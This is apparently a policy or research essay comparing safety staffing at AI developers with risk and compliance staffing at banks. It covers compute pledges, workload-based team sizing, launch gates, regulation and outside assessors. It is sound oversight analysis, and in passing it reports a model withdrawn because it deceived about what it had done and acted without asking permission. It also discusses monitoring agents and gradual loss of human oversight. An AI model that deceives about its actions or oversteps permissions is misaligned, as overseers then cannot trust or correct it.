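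However, the two counts cover different jobs. McKinsey counted only the second line and left out compliance and financial crime. Glass.ai counted anyone who seemed to work on safety, including many people a bank would class as first-line staff, such as alignment researchers who shape how a model trains. If a quarter of the 373 had second-line roles (a guess), the developers' ratio would be 0.8%, about a third of the bank median.

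### Wider counts

One could instead add the compliance staff whom McKinsey left out of its bank figure. BCG's *Risky times call for innovation in bank compliance* reports that they make up 2.9% of staff at the largest global banks, which brings the total to 5.5%. This may count some people twice, because 39% of the compliance functions in BCG's study also cover cybersecurity, which McKinsey treats as part of operational risk. McKinsey's *The compliance function at an inflection point* counts only regulatory compliance staff, who made up 0.79% of employees in a 2018 survey. Adding that figure instead gives 3.4%, the same as for the AI developers.

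Internal audit and first-line controls are harder to estimate. Crowdfund Insider's *Banks Adapting to Digital Transformation By Overhauling Risk Management* (2026) reports that first-line risk management can take 1% to 2% of operating expenses at bigger banks. Second-line risk's share of staff is close to its share of operating expenses, which McKinsey put at about 2.5%, so 1.5% of staff is a reasonable guess for the first line. That guess may be too low, because compliance at the largest banks has 2.9% of staff but takes a median of only 1.7% of costs. Adding a guess of 1% for internal audit brings total control staff to 8% of a bank's employees.

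Some banks' own headcounts are higher still. In *Testimony of Charles W. Scharf* (2023), the head of Wells Fargo told a US Senate committee that the bank had added close to 10,000 people to its risk and control groups. Wells Fargo had about 227,000 employees, so the increase alone was 4.4% of its workforce, more than the entire safety share at the AI developers. In the Netherlands, some 13,000 people work full time on money laundering checks, roughly a fifth of all bank staff, according to DutchNews' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025).

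For AI developers, the last two rows of the table again assume that half of all employees are technical.

| Version | Ratio | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Banks: second-line risk staff | 2.6% | None |
| Banks: the same, plus regulatory compliance narrowly defined | 3.4% | Figures from different surveys can be added |
| Banks: second-line risk staff plus the whole compliance function | 5.5% | The same, with no overlap between the two |
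| Banks: the same, plus internal audit and first-line controls | 8.0% | Audit 1%, first line 1.5% |
| Banks: the same, with branch and call-centre staff taken out of the total | 11.4% | They are 30% of employees |
| Wells Fargo: only the staff it added to risk and control groups | 4.4% | None |
| JPMorgan Chase: everyone associated with controls, 2015 | 18% | None |
| Dutch banks: money-laundering staff only | About 20% | None |
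| AI developers: second-line safety staff | 0.8% | A quarter of the 373 |
| AI developers: Glass.ai's count | 3.4% | None |
| AI developers: the same, as a share of technical staff | 6.8% | Half of employees are technical |
| AI developers: the same, with twice as many safety staff | 13.6% | The crawl also missed half of them |

A critic and a defender of AI developers could each pick two rows that support their case. When safety staff are counted as a share of technical staff, developers rank ahead of banks' risk and compliance staff combined, but behind once the bank figure includes audit and first-line controls. Comparing that share with one based on all bank employees would be unfair because it would exclude developers' salespeople but include banks' tellers.

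### Who is in the total

Wells Fargo had 4,355 branches in 2023. If each employed ten people, which is a guess, branches would account for about 43,600 people, or 19% of the workforce, not counting call centres. AI developers have no branches. If a bank closed half its branches and kept every risk manager, risk managers' share of its staff would rise even though the bank was doing no more to control risk.

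It is unclear how much branch staff dilute the ratio. McKinsey found no obvious tendency for banks that mainly serve households to have lower ratios than banks that mainly serve companies, although we would expect this if branch staff had a large effect. Within banks that do both, however, the ratio was about twice as high in the business serving companies and financial institutions. Perhaps household banks need more risk staff for other reasons, which would hide the effect of the branches.

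Banks and AI developers also differ in size. McKinsey found that a bank with 150,000 employees tends to have a ratio 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points lower than one with 50,000, presumably because one expert or one piece of software can serve a larger business. The four AI developers in Glass.ai's count had fewer than 3,000 employees each on average. If every threefold reduction in size added the same 0.2 to 0.3 points, a bank of that size would have a ratio 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than one with 50,000 employees. The gap between 2.6% and 3.4% is 0.8 points, so size might explain most of it, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the banks McKinsey surveyed.

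### Routine checks and open research

Much of the control work in banks follows set procedures. DutchNews (2026) reports that the Dutch bank ING has about 6,000 people on money-laundering checks, which mostly involve reviewing transactions against fixed rules. Banks can expand this kind of work quickly. DutchNews' *Almost one in 10 ABN Amro staffers are working on financial crime* (2020) reported that ABN Amro had more than 2,000 people working on financial crime, twice as many as six months earlier. An AI developer that doubled its alignment researchers in six months would struggle to find enough qualified people and might not know what work to give them.

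Adding staff also has a more predictable effect at a bank. Twice as many analysts can review roughly twice as many alerts, although 90% or more of alerts can be false alarms, according to BCG. Doubling the number of safety researchers won't necessarily halve the time it takes to find a way to verify a model's intentions, and one good idea could help more than fifty extra people. Banks can also buy proven monitoring software and learn from decades of cases, while safety researchers often have to invent their methods. These differences could mean that an AI developer needs a much higher ratio than a bank, or that extra people would achieve little for now.

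Automation will change the bank figures but may not change how well banks control risk. Dutch banks expect to cut about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work. If nothing else changed, their ratio would fall from about 20% to 17%. Someone who used banks as the benchmark would then ask less of AI developers, even though the developers' risks would be the same.

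### Supervision and past failures

Bank control staff also have legal backing. The Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo in 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 and lifted the limit only in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). Few safety researchers have the advantage of a compliance officer who can tell the chief executive that the bank may not grow until it fixes a problem. Government examiners also do some of the checking but aren't counted in any bank's headcount. Both differences suggest that a bank could manage with fewer control staff than an unsupervised company with the same risks.

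Supervision can also inflate staff numbers. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026) found that the Dutch central bank puts banks with weak controls through long remedial programmes, which have led the banks to check customers rigorously whether or not the risk is high. Some of the 13,000 people may therefore do work that satisfies a supervisor but stops very little crime.

A high ratio of compliance staff can be a sign of past trouble. McKinsey's compliance survey found that the largest compliance functions tended to be at banks under strict scrutiny, in some cases because of recent failures. BCG also links the size of the function to the scrutiny a bank has experienced, as well as to the bank's size and geographic reach. Because some banks may have built large compliance teams after a scandal, a simple comparison across banks could even make compliance staff look harmful.

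### Growth and AI agents

Large banks change size slowly. Wells Fargo had about 227,000 employees at the end of 2023. When it announced the end of the growth limit in June 2025, it reported 215,000. If the 10,000 added control staff had all stayed, their share of the workforce would have risen from 4.4% to 4.7% without any hiring.

AI developers are growing so fast that even their total headcount is often a guess. Epoch AI estimates current staff at OpenAI and Anthropic by assuming that growth has continued at the average rate of the previous six months. Fast growth also means that many safety staff are new, even when the ratio is steady. If a developer doubles in a year, keeps 5% of its staff in safety work and loses nobody, half of its safety staff will have been there for less than a year. A bank of constant size that replaces a tenth of its risk staff each year has far more people who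 remember why a control exists.

The number of employees is also a poor measure of how much risk there is to control. If the imaginary developer with 60 safety FTE among 1,200 people went from 3,000 AI agents at work to 30,000, its ratio would stay at 5%, but it would have 500 agents per safety employee instead of 50. The workload needn't grow tenfold, because one automated monitor can watch many agents. A new model with more dangerous abilities could raise the risk just as much without adding any agents or employees.

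Bank regulators faced a similar problem when they set capital requirements for operational risk. McKinsey notes that the newer standard approach ties the requirement to a bank's size, income and history of losses rather than its headcount. For AI developers, one could divide safety staff by the number of model releases, the hours that agents work or revenue. Each measure has faults. Dividing by revenue, for example, would leave out agents that a developer uses only internally, which are the ones its staff are most likely to lose track of.

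### Comparisons with other industries

Few published sources seem to compare staff counts at AI developers with those in another hazardous industry. Olson's column, published in Mint, contrasts AI with nuclear energy, aviation and pharmaceuticals, which built up their safety systems over decades, often after disasters. The column supports a point about speed and openness, but it gives no staffing figures for any of these industries. AI Frontiers compares ways of managing risk in finance, cybersecurity and environmental protection, also without giving staff counts. It describes nuclear power as an unlikely source of methods for AI because reactor technology changes slowly.

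Safety staff would be hard to count consistently in these industries too. A clinical trial tests whether a drug works and whether it is safe, so the people who run it are as hard to classify as engineers who train a model to follow instructions. An airline's mechanics keep aircraft both safe and on schedule. Depending on whether they count as safety staff, the airline could look far more careful than any AI developer or only about as careful.

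It may be easier to compare how companies assign responsibility than to compare their staffing ratios, because a company of 500 people and a company of 200,000 can both say who is responsible for a risk. According to AI Frontiers, financial institutions make one person responsible for following new threats in each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee. An outsider could ask which person at an AI developer has that job for the risk of a gradual loss of oversight.

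### What a ratio can support

A staffing figure is most useful when a company counts the same group in the same way every year. Deutsche Bank's *Non-Financial Report 2022* lists 1,932 full-time equivalents in the bank's anti-financial-crime unit at the end of that year, an increase of 343, or 22%. It lists 192 contingent workers separately. According to the report, the business divisions and the technology function also have people whose main task is fighting financial crime. We can be fairly confident that the central unit grew, but it is less certain that the bank as a whole put more people on this work, because some of the 343 could have come from other divisions.

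A team's share of staff can rise because the team grows or because total employment falls. FF News reported that Dutch banks had about 8,000 anti-money-laundering staff around 2020, or 10% of all their employees. By 2024 the number had risen by about 60% and the share had doubled to 20%. If the sources for 2020 and 2024 cover the same banks, total employment fell from about 80,000 to 65,000. Without that fall, the share would have reached only 16%.

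A board can also ask managers why the ratio changed. If safety staff at the imaginary developer fell from 5% to 3.5% of employees, its managers might answer that they had automated some tests, renamed a team, or expanded the sales team faster than the rest of the company. The board can check each of these answers, and it might conclude that the fall was harmless.

A staffing ratio cannot show that a company has enough people. The Dutch banks have one of the highest ratios in the table, but the audit office found it unclear whether their checks work, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). Criminals launder an estimated €15 billion to €20 billion a year in the Netherlands. ABN Amro's head of financial crime complained that banks spent €1.4 billion a year on the checks, while the authorities seized about €400 million in criminal assets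 in 2024. Seizures are a poor measure of success because the checks may also deter criminals, but nobody has measured that effect.

Wells Fargo's experience is similar. When Scharf testified about the 10,000 extra people, he also acknowledged that the bank was not yet where it needed to be, and the growth limit stayed in place for another 18 months. Judging whether staffing is adequate requires comparing it with the work that needs doing.

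A staffing ratio also cannot show that one industry is safer than another. Even if banks and AI developers both had 5% of their staff on control work, counted by the same definition, one industry could still have risks ten times as large or controls that work half as well.

### Reasons to publish anyway

Developers should probably publish staffing ratios. People already compare the companies using numbers from a web crawl. The companies that objected to Glass.ai's estimates could have corrected them from their own staff records. An official count would have most of the same limitations, but it would not depend on who keeps their LinkedIn profile up to date. Publishing it would also take little effort, since Deutsche Bank reports its figures in two sentences.

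Most of the obstacles also matter less when a developer is compared with its own past. A definition that misses a third of the safety staff every year gives the wrong ratio but roughly the right trend. If the developer changes its definition, it can publish the ratio under both definitions for a year so that readers can tell a change in staffing from a change in counting.

Disclosing only the total number of safety staff would do little to address slow-failing risks. If the imaginary developer moved ten people from its oversight team to pre-launch testing, its safety ratio wouldn't change. A useful disclosure would break the count down by type of work and list contractors and technical staff separately. Employees could then see the oversight team shrink from fifteen people to five and ask why, long before any harm from the cut could appear.

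Publishing staffing ratios has drawbacks. Managers would be tempted to relabel staff, as they might relabel computing jobs, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of posts. A developer with an unusually large safety team might also see that its rivals manage with less and cut its own, much as banks have converged on the median. That would be a loss, but rivals can already guess roughly how large one another's teams are, while outsiders have much less information.

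Security is a better reason to withhold some detail. A table showing that two people work on detecting stolen models would help a thief. The developer could publish broader categories and give the full breakdown to its board and outside evaluators who already have access to its systems.

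## Ways to set and protect staffing for slow-failing risks

Published staff numbers can show that an oversight team has shrunk, but a company still has to decide how big the team should be and keep it that size when a launch is running late. It can reserve a fixed share of its resources, add up the hours the work takes, estimate how much risk each extra position removes, or hold projects back until safety staff have reviewed them. Lawmakers and outside assessors can also pressure the company.

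### Fixed shares

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

Raising safety's share to a third would be a very large change. Suppose safety gets 6 of every 100 units of a developer's research computing, roughly the share Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026. To reach a third without buying more computing, the developer would have to take about 27 units from its other research, more than a quarter of what that research uses. To reach a third without cutting other research, it would have to add 41 units, giving safety nearly eight times as much computing.

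Bengio and his co-authors presented the figure as comparable to spending on capabilities and didn't derive it from a list of tasks, so it is best read as a judgement about priorities. A fixed share helps with slow-failing risks because nobody has to prove each year that harm is coming. But a developer could spend the whole third on pre-launch tests and have nobody watching for a gradual loss of oversight.

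OpenAI tried a fixed share before that article appeared. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. That October, OpenAI still listed the team among its main safety efforts.

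Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team, about ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team received, so the evidence comes from insiders, some of whom may have left unhappy.

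Even if the company had kept its promise in full, the team's share of computing would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only computing secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and doubled its total every year, the promised 20 units would have made up 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The promise was also unclear about whether the team would get all 20% at once or spread over four years. It would be safer to promise a share of current research computing, publish the amount used each quarter, and make the team's allocation automatic so that its leaders don't have to ask for it.

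A company that reserves chips for a team also needs to reserve enough people to use them. A team with a fifth of the chips and six researchers would probably leave many chips idle, and a product team would soon ask for them. Reserving both together avoids this, although it is harder when hiring is slow.

Relabelling is the other common way a fixed share fails. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring at 20% during development. If that is right, a developer could count the monitoring towards a 20% pledge and do no additional alignment research. The monitoring would be real safety work, but mostly against failures that show up within hours. A ring-fenced share therefore needs a smaller share within it for named slow-failing risks, and an auditor who samples projects to check their labels.

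### Adding up the work

Banks size some control teams by multiplying the number of tasks by the hours each one takes. An AI developer can do the same for model testing. Suppose it produces 12 model versions a year, runs 40 evaluations on each, and needs 60 staff-hours per evaluation to prepare the test, check the transcripts and write up the result. At 1,600 working hours per person per year, the calculation is:

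12 × 40 × 60 ÷ 1,600 = 28,800 ÷ 1,600 = 18 FTE

The 18 people can do 2,400 hours of work a month, exactly enough for one version. If two versions arrive in the same month, the team falls a month behind and never catches up. A team of 24 can do 3,200 hours a month, so it would end that month 1,600 hours behind and clear the backlog over the next two months. The six extra people may look idle in a quiet month, but if a manager cuts them for that reason, the team can no longer clear a backlog.

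The 18 FTE also cover only work that a new model creates. A risk that builds up between launches needs its own list of tasks, with dates that don't depend on a launch. For a gradual loss of oversight, the list could look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Task | Volume | Hours a year | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether product teams understand the code their agents wrote | 8 teams, four times a year, 150 hours each | 4,800 | 3.0 |
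| Read a random sample of agents' actions that the monitors allowed | 500 a week, 10 minutes each | 4,333 | 2.7 |
| Compare how readable each new model's reasoning is with that of older models | 12 versions, 100 hours each | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 10,333 | 6.5 |

Adding a reserve in the same proportion as before brings the total to between eight and nine people, close to the ten posts that the executive gave to the launch. Such a list helps because anyone who wants a smaller team has to say which task to drop. It is easier to agree on whether to read 500 actions a week or 200 than on how much the company cares about oversight.

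The method's main weakness is that whoever writes the list effectively sets the headcount. TD Bank kept its apparent workload down by leaving most transactions out of its monitoring. A developer could similarly drop the evaluations that take longest, or cut the time for each from 60 hours to 40 because an AI agent now writes the first draft. The second change might be sensible, and the company could check by having a few people repeat a sample of evaluations the old way and count what the faster method missed.

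The hours needed are also hardest to estimate for the least developed work. People who have run a test of biological knowledge 30 times know how long it takes, but nobody has run a comprehension audit often enough to know whether it needs 150 hours or 500. The first year's estimate for the audit should therefore have a wide range and a date for revising it.

### Leading indicators

Managers need to notice when a team has become too small. They can track a leading indicator, a measure that worsens before harm occurs, such as the backlog of unfinished work. Suppose three of the 18 evaluators leave and the company doesn't replace them. The team loses 400 hours a month, and after six months the backlog reaches 2,400 hours, the work for an entire model version. The board can then see that the team is short of people before anything has gone wrong for a customer.

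The team could hide this without intending to. If it skips six of the 40 evaluations on each version, it saves 360 hours a month, so the backlog grows by only 40 hours. Someone who looked only at the backlog would think the team had coped well with the departures. The developer therefore has to report skipped tests and vacancies together with the backlog. The age of the oldest unfinished review is also useful, because a team that clears the easy cases first can have a short queue in which one important question has waited a long time.

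An indicator protects staffing only if somebody has to act on it. BP's refinery at Texas City tracked overdue inspections, but the number overdue had no effect on bonuses or budgets. A developer could decide in advance that a backlog of safety work above 1,200 hours for two months in a row automatically opens three posts, or delays the next training run until the backlog falls below that level. If managers would rather change the rule than open the posts, they should have to tell the board.

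These indicators don't measure the quality of the tests. A team can finish all 40 evaluations on time and still miss a dangerous tendency that none of them tests for. The indicators are more useful for detecting decline in a team that was once adequate than for establishing that it was adequate to begin with.

### The value of one more post

Economists would start from the benefit. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set out a well-known version for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm faces a chance v of losing L dollars. If it spends z on protection, the chance falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise:

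(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. One of the forms they studied, in a simple case, is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much each dollar achieves. The best amount to spend is then:

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α, or nothing if αvL is 1 or less

If a risk has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the expected loss vL is $100 million a year. As in the earlier examples, each post costs $270,000.

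| Spending that would halve the risk | Best yearly spending | Posts | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9 million | 33 | 0.10% |
| $10 million | $21.6 million | 80 | 0.32% |
| $100 million | Nothing | 0 | 1% |

The number of posts first rises and then falls to zero as safety work becomes less effective. The firm doesn't need to spend much when a small amount of money achieves a lot, and it shouldn't spend any if money achieves almost nothing. So the difficulty of safety research could be an argument for a bigger team or for no team, depending on how hard the research is.

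For both forms of S that they examined, Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 36.8%, of the expected loss, where e is the base of natural logarithms. In the example, that ceiling is $36.8 million, or 136 posts. The best amount can be far below the ceiling, as the table shows.

Yuliy Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that the bound holds if no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let s be the risk that remains at the best level of spending. The last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/(sL) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Adding these fractions over all z dollars gives ln(v/s) ≥ z/(sL), so z is at most sL × ln(v/s). This is largest when s = v/e, where it equals vL/e.

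Gordon and Loeb's general conditions were weaker. They assumed that spending always helps, each dollar helps less than the last, and enough spending brings the risk as close to zero as one likes. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that under these conditions the optimal amount to spend can reach half of the expected loss. The bound can also fail if a team must reach a minimum size before it achieves much, which is plausible for new research. For example, three people might spend a year building tools that only become useful when a fourth has time to run them.

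The model has more serious problems with slow-failing risks. Gordon and Loeb considered a single period and a firm that is indifferent to risk, and did not intend the model for catastrophic losses. L also includes only the firm's own loss. In the earlier example, the public loss was $100 million, but the firm's small share and the long delay reduced L to about $4 million, which would cut the 33 posts in the first row of the table to about four.

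The probability, v, is also hard to estimate. If it could be anywhere between 0.01% and 5%, the first row gives anywhere from 0 to 79 posts. A security team estimating the risk of a stolen model can at least look at how often thieves break into similar companies. There is no such record for a gradual loss of oversight, and a few uneventful years wouldn't narrow the range much.

A developer can still work backwards from the model to find how large the risk would have to be to justify a proposed team. Ten posts cost $2.7 million a year. If $1 million of spending would halve the risk of a $10 billion loss, the posts' benefit to society exceeds their cost whenever the yearly risk is above about one in 2,700. If halving the risk would take $10 million, the threshold is about one in 800. This is useful when people cannot agree on a probability, because they might still agree that it is higher than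 one in 800.

### Gates that wait for safety staff

Gates stop a project from moving to its next stage until safety staff have finished a defined piece of work, and they don't require a probability estimate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), use by the company's own employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

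OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an aspiration. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman said the company now prepares them before certain runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly.

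A gate makes a shortage of evaluators expensive. The team in the earlier example finishes a review in a month with 18 evaluators and in six weeks with 12. If a month's delay costs the company $20 million, being six evaluators short costs it about $10 million on a single launch, while employing those six would cost $1.6 million a year in pay.

A product manager facing that delay can ask for more evaluators or for a shorter review. A gate protects staffing only if the standard for passing stays fixed and the number of reviewers can change. Altman has acknowledged that evaluations and monitoring carry significant costs, and he said that competition must not push capabilities ahead of the industry's ability to understand and monitor its models.

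OpenAI's decision in September to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it will hold a model back. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is a weaker test of the gate because the faults showed up in tests before launch and customers would have noticed them, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to scrap the release.

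### Who can waive a gate

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The November post is less strict about the stage reviews, whose conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The people who can waive a gate therefore also want the product to succeed, so it matters whether the board's committee hears about a waiver before or after the launch.

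The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, a rival's release could reduce the work required of a safety team and so weaken the case for keeping its staff.

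A company could make waivers harder for managers to get without banning them. It could require each waiver to have a named approver and an expiry date, and to be sent to the board committee within a few days. The number of waivers per quarter would then also be a leading indicator. If a company waives one review in 40 one year and six in 40 the next, it probably has too few reviewers or too many launches.

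### Harm that builds up after release

A gate applies at a particular moment, so it suits a test for dangerous knowledge better than a harm that grows over years of use. The 2025 framework's criteria for choosing risks are also biased against slow harms. To be a "tracked" category, with regular evaluations and safeguards, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual loss of oversight might qualify as irremediable if people could never regain control, but its early stages, when a few more staff could reverse it, would not. Gradual loss of oversight might also fail the measurability requirement, because the measures are still primitive.

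OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and said it would handle it through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to cover a related risk, harmful manipulation, in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet California's law and the EU's Code. That document applies to models already released outside the company, and sometimes to models used internally if they might get around oversight.

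OpenAI's safety-case guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For released models, OpenAI has promised to reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerges. But evidence of a slow harm rarely emerges unless someone is looking for it, so the promise depends on how well a team follows users over time.

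A developer could instead make permission expire, by requiring a new review every six months to keep a model on sale, or by refusing to start a new training run unless the last comprehension audit is less than six months old. The oversight team would then have a deadline that product managers care about, which it has lacked so far. The risk is that the audit becomes a formality, completed the week before training starts.

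OpenAI has also proposed gates for the whole industry. On November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. This would be a gate for a slow-failing risk, and because it would apply to every developer, a careful company would not fall behind its competitors by assigning staff to monitoring work.

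InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits it proposes and what governments would do. The company wants to set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between developers and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

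### What the law requires

The law requires little of developers on staffing. The EU's Code of Practice calls for appropriate resources for the people who manage severe risks but sets no number or percentage. Banking rules that call for "sufficient" resources are similar. A regulator that doubted a team was large enough could ask to see the developer's workload calculation.

The Code is more useful for slow-failing risks in other respects. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories also monitor their models after release and normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This creates recurring work that needs staff and doesn't depend on the launch schedule.

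California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance ensures they follow their own procedures. The act sets no minimum for safety staff. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so harm spread thinly over millions of users would not qualify, however large the total.

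A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If it promised in the framework to keep at least eight people on oversight, the state could in principle enforce that promise. For that reason, a company's lawyers will presumably advise against including such a number.

The law also protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and pass reports on to their officers and directors. An evaluator could use this channel to report that nobody has time to run a test for bioweapons knowledge. It is less clear that two vacancies on an oversight team would count as such a danger.

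New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's approach. It relies on published procedures and incident reports and sets no staffing minimum. Unlike California, New York places its new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This could matter later because the department also supervises banks, so it has experience judging whether a control function has enough people.

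### Embedded assessors

OpenAI's product managers cannot reassign the assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but the November 2026 agreements provide little staff time. According to thezvi, Apollo will send six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. A gradual loss of oversight could easily take longer than either engagement to become visible.

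The assessors also have less access than Altman promised in September, when he said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

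This matters for staffing because training records will not show that a team is too busy to keep reading agents' code. The people doing the work are the most likely to mention it, but they may not do so with the company listening. Even if they do, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

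OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a first attempt. But thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which would include any promised headcount or review. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to a contract for extra research staff than to an audit.

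### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR went deeper in its work at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Zvi, its data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing records, internal surveys, about 15 interviews, and headcounts with the progress attributed to particular staff. An assessor with that access could also count safety staff by team and check the count against what they had worked on, which would settle many disputes about outside estimates.

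METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the increase was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. With a lot of uncertainty, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

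Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

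Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said the project was separate from the company's promise to host embedded evaluators.

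METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it depends on their goodwill in other ways. They give it access and free use of their models, and when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR has still been willing to disagree in public. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

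METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's public findings that the company had crossed this second threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

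### Staffing for a faster pace

If testing grew in proportion to the pace of progress, the 18 evaluators would have to increase to 36, or to 23 at METR's lower figure and 54 at its upper figure. Proportional growth is only a guess. A developer that improves its models twice as fast might release twice as many versions, or the same number with larger jumps between them. Larger jumps need new tests, because a model that can work alone for a week can do things that nobody thought to test in a model that could work for an hour.

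AI agents will do some of the extra work. If they make evaluators one and a half times as productive, 24 people could do the work of 36. But agents help least with tasks meant to have people understand something. The oversight team's sample of 500 agent actions takes just as long to read even when the rest of the company speeds up. If a second AI system reads the sample instead, the team is no longer measuring what people understand.

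Hiring also takes time. Suppose safety work grows by 50% a year and a new evaluator becomes useful a year after the job is advertised. A developer that needs 18 people today should already be recruiting for a team of 27, or its team will be a third too small in a year. A company that waits for a backlog before hiring will always be late, so developers should recalculate the safety workload whenever they measure a change in the pace of research.

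Assessing whole companies at regular intervals would make such checks routine. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise designed to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone released a model. Several developers shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI.

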